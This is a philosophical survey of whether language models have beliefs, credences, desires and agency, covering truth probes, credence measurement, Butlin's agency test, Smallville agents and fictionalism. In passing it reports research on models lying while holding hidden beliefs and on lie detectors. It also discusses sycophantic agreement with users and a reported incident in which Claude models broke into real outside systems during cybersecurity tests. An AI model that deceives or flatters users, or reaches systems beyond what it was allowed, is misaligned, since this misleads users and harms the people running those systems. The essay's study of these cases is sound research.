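The first part of the penalty is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second is small when one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. But a probe can keep both parts small without tracking truth. If it gives 0.97 to every statement without "not" and 0.03 to every statement with it, the penalty is only 0.0009, and the probe is right about half the time. Levinstein and Herrmann got a very similar result when they tried the method. In the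 model's last layer, the probe's outputs averaged 0.968 for the plain statements and 0.035 for the negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%.

Both ways of finding beliefs failed, but LLaMA may still have represented truth in some way the probes missed. Even an accurate probe would not settle whether a model has beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. That person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts. A probe could likewise turn information in a model's activations into correct answers that play no part in what the model does, which is why the use condition matters.

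### Lies, personas and edits

Later work dealt with the problem of negation, at least for simple sentences. *Truth is Universal* presents a classifier that distinguishes simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy. Detectors have done much worse on the harder tests researchers have since made.

A good test of a lie detector needs a model whose statements contradict its beliefs, which requires knowing what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to have hidden beliefs and verified the beliefs by reading the models' chains of reasoning. Cooney compared four lie detectors: two probes, one detector based on the model's output probabilities, and one that judged its written reasoning. When models lied because a prompt gave them a motive, all four detectors worked better on more capable models,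 across 31 models of very different sizes. On the models with trained-in hidden beliefs, the probes and the probability-based detector did much worse. Only the detector that judged written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Cooney notes that this result is partly an artefact, because the verification method favoured beliefs that show up in the reasoning.

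Role-play raises a different difficulty. If a model playing a conspiracy theorist writes that the moon landings were faked, a probe for truth could reasonably either flag the claim as false or treat it as true, as the character does. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, and tested eight existing probes on them. Many probes failed, especially when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. This suggests that some were reacting to the role-play rather than to whether an answer was false.

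These failures undermine any confident claim to have identified a particular belief from a model's activations. They are not good evidence that models lack beliefs, because detecting a lie is harder than detecting a belief. A lie detector must pick up a mismatch between what a model represents and what it writes, and it can miss the mismatch even if the model has the belief.

Editing a model gives more direct evidence about use. Chalmers discusses a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues located the part of a model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They changed that part so that the model would answer "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the change affected more than one sentence. But given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome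 could use that belief in both directions. The edited state therefore guided behaviour, as a belief does, but was only loosely connected to the rest of what the model had stored. The model was small by today's standards, and an edit might change only one of several places where a model stores the same fact.

### How confident is a model?

Beliefs come in degrees. A person can be nearly certain that Paris is the capital of France and only fairly confident that it will rain tomorrow. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and express it as a probability. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that AI researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences to models, and that models may well have them, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also examine three ways of measuring credences and find problems with each.

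The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in a claim is to ask it. But the model samples its reply, so it could answer "95%" one time and give a different number the next. This objection alone isn't very damaging, because researchers can ask many times and look at the spread of answers.

The second method estimates a model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. But the counts depend on settings that users can change. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely answer more frequent, and raising it does the opposite. Some systems also sample only from the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability. If that share is one half, a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 will answer "Paris" every time. The model's weights are the same under every setting, so these frequencies can't all measure its confidence. Keeling and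 Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the whole distribution. This removes the distortion, but in their view nobody has yet explained why the resulting frequencies should match the model's credences.

The third method reads the probabilities directly, without sampling. The trouble is that a model assigns probabilities to tokens, and credences are about claims. Here is an invented example for the prompt "The capital of France is":

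| Next token | Probability | How the sentence might go on |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.80 | It ends there |
| the | 0.10 | "the city of Paris" |
| located | 0.06 | "located on the Seine" |
| Any other | 0.04 | Various |

A model could be certain that Paris is the capital of France and still produce these numbers, because some of the probability goes to other ways of saying the same thing. The gap between probability and belief can be much larger. If the prompt is "Tom got every capital wrong. For France he wrote", a good model will give "Paris" a probability near zero because it has the information that Paris is the right answer. If the prompt asks the model to copy out the word "Paris", the probability will be near 1 whatever the model believes.

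Asking a yes-or-no question helps, but not enough. Suppose that in reply to "Is Paris the capital of France?" a model gives "Yes" 0.70, other words for yes 0.08, "No" 0.08, "probably" 0.12, and irrelevant words such as "triangle" 0.02. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.70, and counting all the words for yes gives 0.78. Ignoring everything except words for yes and no gives

$$\frac{0.78}{0.78 + 0.08} \approx 0.91$$

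Keeling and Street object to each of these. The last leaves out "probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim just as "Yes" does, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing "probably" with a 70% chance of writing "Yes". Rewording the question without changing its meaning can also change all these probabilities.

Their arguments show that no simple formula turns a model's outputs into its credences. The outputs may still be useful, because if 80% of the claims to which a model gives a probability of 0.8 are true, users know how far to trust those claims. But a model could achieve this by imitating a well-informed expert, so its probabilities can be useful without measuring its own confidence.

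People's beliefs can also be tested by their choice of bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. An AI agent's decisions about whether to check a claim before relying on it are a partial substitute. If an agent regularly looked up claims it gave low probabilities and acted without checking on claims it gave high ones, those probabilities would play one of the roles that confidence plays in people.

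### Opposite answers

A chatbot might answer "yes" when a user asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, but also agree when a user writes, "Sydney is the capital of Australia, isn't it?" Goldstein and Levinstein regard this sort of instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. One could conclude that the chatbot has no belief about the matter, two beliefs, or one belief that it expresses badly.

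Goldstein and Levinstein develop the second and third options. On the second, each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. One might aim to win at chess and another to write a poem. This is more plausible for aims than for beliefs about geography, since every conversation draws on the same stored facts about Australia. It also doesn't resolve the conflict if the chatbot gives both answers in the same conversation.

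On the third option, the chatbot believes throughout that Canberra is the capital but agrees with the user about Sydney to please them. This fits what is known of post-training, in which raters may reward agreement. But anyone can explain away any inconsistency by supposing a hidden belief, so the belief needs evidence other than the answers it is meant to explain. Cooney's results show how hard it is to get such evidence from activations.

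Behaviour can sometimes show what a chatbot believes when it agrees with a user that Sydney is Australia's capital. Researchers could give it tasks in which agreeing with the user brings no advantage, such as addressing a letter to the Australian parliament or planning a trip that ends in the capital. If it chooses Canberra in nearly all of them, whatever the wording, it has one belief, which its answer about Sydney failed to express. If it consistently sends the letter to Canberra but ends the trip in Sydney, it is better described as having two conflicting beliefs that different tasks bring out, as people sometimes do. If its choices change with irrelevant details, such as the order in which a prompt lists the two cities, there is little reason to say that it believes either city is the capital.

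Some cases will fall between having a belief and lacking one. Chalmers compares them to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's "in-between believing" in people, who may lack a definite belief but have something like one in certain contexts. He adds that unreliability on some questions doesn't count against belief on others. When a model gives the same answer however a question is worded, that suggests a belief, whether true or false. So unstable answers to some questions are a good reason to deny that a model has those particular beliefs, but a poor reason to conclude that it has no beliefs at all.

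### Attitudes that need not match human ones

Researchers who want to predict what a model will do may not need to settle whether its states are really beliefs. Chalmers proposes that they look for generalised propositional attitudes, which include states that resemble human beliefs and desires but may lack some of their features. AI researchers already have less loaded words for some of these, such as a system's "model" of its surroundings, its "goals" and its "probabilities". The contents of these states may also differ from those of human beliefs and desires. For example, a bee's map-like picture of its surroundings can be right or wrong even though it isn't structured like a sentence.

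The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, an automatic record of a system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. The idea builds on David Lewis's 1974 question of what an imaginary man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can record nearly everything that happens inside a model.

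Existing methods provide only parts of such a log. Methods that list the concepts active in a model would find "kill" and "humans" in both an instruction to kill humans and an instruction not to. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress with probes that find the names and countries in a text, work out which belong together, and so recover claims such as "Greg lives in Italy". But their method covers only the kinds of claim they prepared it for, and it finds what a model takes to be true, not its goals. A written chain of reasoning is already in sentences and may mention goals, but it can misreport how the model reached its answer, as Claude's explanation of its addition did.

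One objection is that generalised attitudes are too easy to have. Chalmers accepts that even a thermostat has them, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70. An eliminativist could therefore agree that ChatGPT has generalised attitudes and still deny that it believes anything. Chalmers replies that there are several notions of belief, and that disputes over which is the real one are at least partly verbal. That seems right about borderline cases, but some notions are more demanding than others. A thermostat's reading can be accurate and guide the heating, but tests of coherence and stability don't apply to a thermostat, because it has no other beliefs for the reading to fit with and can't be asked the same question in different ways. These tests do apply to a language model, which can pass or fail them.

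## Desire, intention and agency

A belief guides behaviour only in combination with a desire. Ana's belief that it is raining leads her to take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, but not if she wants to get wet. On the standard view in philosophy, which owes most to Donald Davidson, taking the umbrella is an action because a belief and a desire cause it and give her a reason for it. Ana's sneeze has a cause, but she has no reason for it, so it is not an action.

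Intention, unlike desire, involves a commitment. Ana may want to see a film and also want to go to a concert on the same evening, but she can't sensibly intend to do both. The philosopher Michael Bratman stressed that once she settles on the film, her intention keeps her from reconsidering every few minutes and leads her to work out the means, such as buying a ticket and catching a bus.

Many researchers require much less of an agent. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) counts a system as an agent if it behaves as though it were trying to push the world in a particular direction. Striano's *Can artificial agents act?* also argues that purposeful behaviour is enough, given a suitable theoretical framework. Van Duijn and colleagues also require an agent to adapt, by observing the effects of its actions and using them to change how it acts.

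| System | Behaves as if it had a goal | Adapts to the results of what it does | Acts from beliefs, desires and intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | No | No |
| Base model | Perhaps, if the goal is accurate prediction | Within a prompt, if at all | Little reason to think so |
| Chatbot | Yes, such as giving a useful answer | To some extent, within a conversation | Disputed |
| Tool-using agent | Yes, such as making a program work | Yes | Disputed, but with the strongest case |

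A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps a room near that temperature, but it doesn't adapt. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. By contrast, if a coding agent's repair makes a program worse, the agent can read the error message and try something else. So on the thinner views, some systems built on language models easily count as agents. This doesn't help full realists much, because they want to argue from answering to acting and from acting to intentions, and only the standard view makes intentions part of acting.

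### Butlin's test

Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Eleos AI Research, proposes a test that falls between the thin views and the standard one. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he counts something as an agent if it can produce outputs that are explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value, which is usefulness as a means to something else. A system has this sensitivity if information about its goals changes it in ways that make it better at reaching them through several steps.

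Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, can produce this sensitivity because it takes later rewards into account. Let $r_1, r_2, \dots$ be the rewards after each step, and let $\gamma$ be a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system learns to increase the total

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Suppose a game character can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or a key that earns nothing itself but opens a chest worth 10 points on the next step. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, taking the coin is worth 1 and taking the key is worth 9, so a well-trained system takes the key.

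In the abstract of *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* on PhilPeople, Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not. A program that learns to label photographs by supervised learning is scored on each photograph separately, and its answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. Pretraining a language model is similar, because the next word on a web page is the same whatever the model predicted.

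In the slides, he judges four kinds of language system. A chatbot without further training is borderline, and the verdict depends on how systematically it can learn from the text in its prompt. One trained on people's ratings passes, because it has learned to choose early tokens that lead to a good reply. But developers trained it on single replies rather than whole conversations, so it has learned to take only short steps. Agents that store memories and draw conclusions from them also pass. The clearest pass is Reflexion, which evaluates each of its attempts and uses what it learns in the next.

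One could object that the sensitivity belongs to the training procedure, not to the chatbot. When a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food, its own brain makes the change. Developers change a chatbot's weights by running a separate program, and the weights stay fixed while people use the chatbot. The objection is weaker against an agent that notes why an attempt failed and then tries another method, because the running system does the learning itself.

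### What desire adds

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man, often called Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and sees nothing good about a radio being on. Some state in him combines with his beliefs to make him turn radios on, as a desire would, yet he seems to have no reason to do so. Butlin concludes that having a goal that guides behaviour is not enough for desire, and adds two conditions.

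One condition is that the system must use the goal in practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do. If its actions don't serve the goal, the process that selected them must count as having failed. Pretraining instead judges a model by how well it predicts text, so if the model is continuing a story about a clumsy burglar, a hopeless plan may be the right prediction. Whether a model has also learned to reason practically is an empirical question, since it might only imitate people who do.

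*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that language models act as agents. It argues that brains evolved to control bodies, with prediction as a by-product, whereas developers first optimise a language model for prediction and later adapt it for control. This contrast is weaker for models that developers have rewarded for completing tasks. If the task is to repair a program, for example, a plan that leaves the program broken earns no reward, however closely it resembles what a programmer would write. Such training is a good reason to expect some practical reasoning, though it doesn't rule out imitation in unfamiliar situations.

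Butlin's other condition is that a system's desires must come from processes that tend to make them fit together. For example, a person who wants to be a pianist but hates practising will feel frustrated, and may give up the ambition or come to enjoy the work. Millière and Buckner report that most language-model agents do not meet this condition because designers specify their goals.

Some desires, such as thirst and hunger, don't seem to need such a history, and evolution gave people a taste for sugar regardless of their other aims. Butlin's position on hunger is consistent, because he had argued in an earlier paper that it is a basic drive and not a desire, but this makes his notion of desire very demanding. A sceptic who uses it to deny that chatbots want anything should also be prepared to deny that being hungry is enough for an animal to want food.

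### Degrees of agency

Agency may also come in degrees. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) write about AI systems exercising some degree of agency, by which they mean a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2024) proposes five dimensions of agency, each a matter of degree, instead of choosing a single definition. One system can rank higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others, so there may be no answer to which is more of an agent overall.

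| Dimension | What a little of it requires | What a lot of it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations, despite disturbances | Choosing actions by the value of their expected outcomes |
| Autonomy | Becoming active without someone else's prompt | Learning flexibly and developing goals that no designer supplied |
| Efficacy | Affecting surroundings while a person only supervises | Acting on the physical world without human help |
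| Planning | A learned sensitivity to instrumental value | Coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Reflecting on those reasons and endorsing or revising them |

In its stronger form, goal-directedness requires a system to keep track of what an action is likely to cause and of how good each result would be. For an action $a$ and possible outcomes $s$, it calculates the expected value

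$$EV(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,V(s)$$

and picks the action with the highest. A system acting from habit has only learned that certain actions pay off in certain situations. Psychologists can tell the two apart in rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. A rat that at once presses less was acting for the food, and one that presses as before was acting from habit. Researchers could test an AI agent in a similar way, by telling it halfway through a task that the customer no longer wants one of two reports. An agent that acts for its goals should drop the steps that served only that report and keep those that serve both.

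Dung gave language models low scores for autonomy and efficacy. ChatGPT acted only when prompted, and it produced only text, so a person had to carry out any further action. Dung's verdict on efficacy covered only unaugmented models, which leaves out the agents of 2026. An agent that edits files and runs programs clearly has some efficacy. It usually lacks the highest degree, which requires acting on the physical world, but this requirement now seems too narrow, since changing a bank's records can matter more than moving a chair.

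Millière and Buckner's conclusion about autonomy, that LLM-based agents are more like passive tools than self-initiating actors, has held up better. An agent can work for a long time after a single request, and its operators can set a timer or an incoming email to start it, but somebody still chooses the task and the trigger. Agents also set subgoals, such as finding the file that contains an error, but these serve a goal that came from outside. The conclusion is therefore right about where most of their goals come from, though "passive" is a poor description of how they pursue them.

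Dung's last dimension, intentionality, is close to the standard view of agency. Here the word means acting on purpose, not being about something. Dung proposes that a system has intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them. Many models write out reasons before they act and revise them when they find a mistake. Whether this counts depends on whether the written reasons are the ones that guide the action, and Claude's textbook explanation of how it adds numbers shows that they may not be.

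### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi holds an intermediate view of agency. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that systems such as ChatGPT can act successfully without being intelligent. He and Jeff Sanders had earlier proposed that an agent needs only to interact with its surroundings, change its own state without an external trigger, and change the rules by which it does so. None of this requires beliefs or desires. On such a view, engineers have separated successful action from intelligence, though the two occur together in people. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates without any understanding of what they are.

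Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, doesn't accept this description's claim that language models lack intelligence, and she questions its claim that they are agents. She prefers a narrower notion, on which an agent is something that things can be "up to". When Ana decides between the film and the concert, the choice is up to her. It is hard to say what was up to a chatbot that answered "Madrid", since the question allowed only one good answer. More is up to an agent that can choose among several methods of repairing a program.

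Floridi's view is useful for questions about safety or responsibility, because a system can cause harm whether or not it has a mind. It is less convincing as an account of how current agents succeed. A dishwasher works because its designers foresaw dirty plates and arranged everything around them. Nobody foresees each error that a coding agent encounters, so something in the agent has to relate the error to the goal. An account of the agent's success has to explain how this happens, whether or not Floridi calls it intelligence. Freire and colleagues use the more cautious term "agentic tool" for systems that pursue specified goals with some autonomy. The term doesn't presuppose human-like intentions or specify what goes on inside the system.

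### Goals stored as sentences

In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2025) think that some language agents have beliefs and desires that people can read directly. These agents combine a language model with files that record observations, goals and plans in English. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built for 25 characters, each run by such an agent. The software stores a character's observations as sentences in its memory. The language model rates each memory's importance, draws general conclusions from the memories, and writes a plan for the next day. One character began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do and used their suggestions.

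Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply three conditions from Jerry Fodor. A theory attributes beliefs and desires to a system if it describes states that

- have contents that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied;
- have causal powers;
- largely conform to the generalisations of folk psychology, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

A Smallville character's sentences seem to meet all three. The best candidate for a belief is a sentence in its memory that states what it believes, and for a desire, a sentence beginning "You desire that". Changing these sentences changes what the character does, usually in the way folk psychology predicts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agents have a language of thought, which is English. Their argument doesn't depend on finding beliefs in the model's activations, which has proved difficult. The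 agent's files can contain representations even if the model has no robust ones.

One objection is that the sentences are only labels. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked researchers who named part of a program UNDERSTAND and then supposed that it understood. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Language agents do fairly well on this test because the language model processes the wording of the sentences. Renaming a procedure in an ordinary program does not change what it does, but if somebody replaced the sentence about the party with "G0034", the character would stop planning the party.

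Even so, a stored sentence need not have its ordinary meaning for the agent. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that the design of these agents makes their behaviour predictable by folk psychology. A reader replied with the example of an agent that stores the opposite of each task and reverses it before acting, so that its files might contain "Do not write a poem" when it is about to write one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that anyone who knows how the agent works can translate its files correctly. That is a good answer, but it means that a sentence's role in the system determines which desire it expresses, if any, and that reading the file is not enough to identify that desire.

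A stronger version of the objection is that the language model may use the sentences as a novelist uses notes about characters. A novelist may write down what each character wants and then work out what they would do. The notes affect what happens in the novel, and folk psychology fits the characters well, but fictional characters don't want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore add a Reality Requirement. A marionette has no beliefs or desires, however lifelike its movements, because each movement is explained by what the puppeteer believes and wants about that movement. The same applies to the novelist's characters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it also applies to companies, since a company sues only because a lawyer has beliefs about what the company is doing.

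The language model might be the puppeteer of a Smallville character. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the case for attitudes is weaker for the model than for the agent, and that if the model does have them, some AI system still has beliefs and desires. This reply shows that the requirement can't be used to deny attitudes to both the model and the agent. But it doesn't address the possibility that the model has no beliefs in the full sense and still represents what a party planner would do. The character's goal would then work much as the novelist's notes do.

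The Radioman case raises a further difficulty. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, real attraction differs from compulsion in that the urge comes from reasoning about how to promote one's goals as a whole. The character's wish to invite her neighbours passes this test because invitations serve the party, but her wish for the party serves no further goal. Many human desires serve no further goal either, but people weigh them against other things they care about. Smallville's designers could have tested whether the character does the same by giving her a sick friend who needed her that evening. If she dropped the party to help her friend, that would suggest her wish for it was more than a standing instruction.

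Plans can similarly play the role of intentions. Each character's plan shapes the next day, leads the character to take the necessary steps, and changes when circumstances do, which meets most of the requirements in Bratman's account. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, warn against presuming that agents built on language models can sustain coherent goals, since these agents inherit the models' unpredictability despite additions such as external memory. Whether a plan amounts to an intention therefore depends on whether the agent keeps to it when its prompts change in irrelevant ways, which we can't determine from the file containing the plan.

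### What a chatbot's choices reveal

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the question as interpretationists, who ask which beliefs and desires make the best sense of a system's behaviour. The choice between rival descriptions of a chatbot's desires therefore matters, and the useful ones are more specific than "It wants to predict the next token". For example, "It wants to help the user" predicts that the chatbot will correct a mistake in a program even if the user hasn't noticed it. "It wants the user's approval" often predicts the same behaviour. But if the user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a chatbot that wants to help should disagree, while one that wants approval should give in.

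Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for desires in a more systematic way. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would come out as indifferent. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average value $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, chosen to fit the model's answers as well as possible. On this theory, the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

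$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If two outcomes have average values of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

The answers of larger models fitted this pattern better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the probability was below 1%. Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Mazeika and colleagues concluded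 that value systems emerge in models as they grow.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question such conclusions. They studied claims that models share the values of particular cultures, and found that the models' apparent preferences varied greatly with the format of the questions. Small differences in method could change an evaluation's result. Forced choices are especially unreliable because a model that values all lives equally still has to name one option. A slight tendency to choose one country, repeated over many questions, can then look like a strong opinion.

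The two studies are compatible. A model can give consistent answers to one kind of question and different but equally consistent answers to another, in which case the first set shows an orderly pattern but not a preference that holds across situations. Freedom from cycles is also weaker evidence than it may seem. A price list has no cycles either, and a model that had learned how people typically rank outcomes would show the same order. Better evidence would come from choices with consequences, such as an agent built on the model giving up time or part of its task to bring about the outcome the model ranked higher.

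### Explaining an agent's mistakes

Developers already use beliefs and goals to explain what their agents do. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that the models had been led to believe were simulations. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

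This explanation makes two claims, one about something like belief and one about something like desire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instructions made it 99% likely that the setting was simulated, and that the models then saw evidence 50 times as likely in a real setting as in a simulated one. The odds that the setting was real should rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34%. A model that stayed at 1% discounted the evidence, and needs to get better at judging whether a setting is real. If a model reached 34% and carried on, it weighed the evidence properly but gave too little weight to the harm it might do, and needs to be more cautious when it isn't sure.

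Someone who denies that models have beliefs could say that "discounted evidence" is shorthand for a habit of completing exercises regardless of signs that the systems are real. That explanation makes different predictions from the claim that the models weighed evidence. If they had only a habit, stronger evidence that the systems were real should have made no difference. If they were weighing evidence, enough of it should make them stop, and the same evidence should have a similar effect in another form. Researchers could also look for an internal state that tracks whether the setting is real, then change it and see whether the model becomes more careful.

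Anthropic's explanation is literally true only if the models have a state that represents their surroundings as simulated, responds at least slightly to evidence, and affects what they do. The models don't need to feel convinced, be able to reflect on their reasons, or hold the same view in the next conversation. Chalmers's generalised attitudes would be enough. A full realist will call such a state a belief, while someone with stricter standards for coherence and stability will not. Both can use it to predict when an agent will go wrong. The recklessness is harder to interpret because people had given the models the goal they pursued.

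## As-if attitudes and what would have them

People who disagree about whether an agent really believes it is in a simulation can agree that ascribing this belief helps predict what it will do. On one view the belief is real because the prediction works, on another it is make-believe, and others leave open whether it is real. It is also unclear what would have the belief, since "the model" can mean a trained network, a copy of it running on a server, a conversation, or the character a user meets in that conversation.

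### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone predicting what a chess program will do could take the physical stance and calculate the currents in its circuits. They could take the design stance and assume it will work as designed, for example by starting a new game when someone presses a button. Or they could take the intentional stance, treat it as a rational player that wants to win, and predict that it will take an undefended queen. Only the intentional stance is practical for predicting the program's moves.

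Interpretationists think there is nothing more to having beliefs than being reliably predictable in this way. Dennett called beliefs "real patterns", and a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every detail. Suppose 1,000 squares in a row alternate between black and white, except for ten mistakes. Listing every colour takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule and then the position of each mistake takes about 10 bits per mistake, because $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$, so the total is

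$$L(\text{rule}) + 10 \times 10 \text{ bits}$$

where $L(\text{rule})$ is the length of the rule. That is much shorter than 1,000 bits, so the pattern is real despite the mistakes. If the colours were random, no rule would help. Similarly, a chatbot can have a belief and sometimes answer out of line with it, but not if its answers are a jumble.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) applies this test to chatbots. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball called Wilson. If Chuck and his brother separately explained Wilson's behaviour in psychological terms, there would be no reason for their explanations to agree, and physics would predict the ball's behaviour better than either. But two users who guess whether a chatbot will refuse a request can check their guesses against its reply and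 correct them in the same direction.

On this view, the claim "the chatbot believes that Canberra is the capital" is false if other attitudes predict its behaviour better, or if a description without attitudes predicts it just as well. Keeling and Street give the example of a chatbot that a user has merely told to be a pirate. The instruction and the system's function of predicting text may be enough to explain its pirate clichés.

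Interpretationism is a form of realism that requires little of a system for it to have beliefs. Its dispute with stricter accounts is substantive, because if predictability were enough for belief, Ned Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table, would have beliefs. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that the view ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. Keeling and Street examine what would follow for chatbots if interpretationism were true, without arguing that it is.

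### Make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that people who treat a chatbot as a speaker are usually playing a game of make-believe. The main example is ELIZA playing a therapist called DOCTOR. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write the program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory replies that if she had really believed she was talking to a new form of life, she would probably have worried about switching the computer off at night. Mallory compares her instead to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

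People can also learn from make-believe. Imagining Italy as a boot helps them remember that the town of Crotone is on its arch. Similarly, someone who imagines asking Siri when a film starts can learn the time, as long as the system behind Siri is reliable. "Siri says that the film is on at eight" is literally false, according to Mallory, but the listener learns something useful about the film from it.

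Fictionalists hold that statements attributing speech or beliefs to current chatbots are literally false. Such statements can still be right or wrong within the game of make-believe, because the chatbot's text determines what users should imagine. If ELIZA prints a question about the user's family, a user who reports that DOCTOR gave advice is wrong. Fictionalism differs from realism in substance, since Mallory thinks these systems lack the capacities people imagine they have. But Mallory restricts the theory to the chatbots of the time and allows that later systems might really use language.

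Mallory argues that make-believe is more plausible than mass delusion, but users could be right, or could be using "says" in an undemanding literal sense. There is also linguistic evidence against pretence. Agents raise a further difficulty. Suppose an agent deletes a folder overnight, and an engineer explains that it believed the files were duplicates. Nobody was pretending at the time, and an imaginary belief can't delete a folder. A fictionalist can reply that some real state of the system caused the deletion and that the engineer used "belief" to refer to it. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open whether the state is a belief.

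### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers sets that question aside by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes that the files are duplicates if a suitable scheme of interpretation can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as believing this. Quasi-desires are defined the same way. If the agent quasi-believes that the files are duplicates and quasi-desires to remove duplicates, one can expect it to delete them. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers doesn't offer his definition as a theory of belief. Quasi-beliefs depend only on behaviour, unlike his generalised attitudes, which are states inside a system.

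An agent doesn't need a mind to have a quasi-belief, but ascribing one to it is a mistake if its behaviour doesn't fit, for instance if it goes on to treat the two sets of files as different. Chalmers thinks current models are inconsistent on some subjects but consistent enough on many others to have a large number of quasi-beliefs.

Interpretationists think that every quasi-belief is a belief, so for them this view differs from realism only in wording. Someone who thinks that belief requires the right internal states can accept all the quasi-beliefs and still deny that any of them are beliefs. The term "quasi-belief" is useful because both sides can use it, as long as nobody takes "quasi" to mean "not real".

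*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that even ELIZA could have a quasi-desire to learn about its user, although ELIZA and a language model seem to differ in more than degree. The essay adds that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether models have beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. How urgent this is depends on the purpose. Quasi-beliefs are enough for an engineer who wants to know which files an agent will delete, but someone who wants to know whether a chatbot lied needs to know what it really believed.

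### Shanahan on the word "belief"

In his 2022 paper, *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob and a simple chatbot, BOT, which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi", and Alice may naturally say that both knew it. Shanahan accepts this as harmless shorthand, like saying that a phone "thinks we're in the car park". But unlike BOT, Bob knows who is asking and what she wants to find out, and if she doubts him he can look the answer up or debate it with her. Shanahan adds that a model that continues "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little" hasn't learned a fact about the world, and that knowing "Burundi" is likely to come next is likewise different from knowing where Burundi is.

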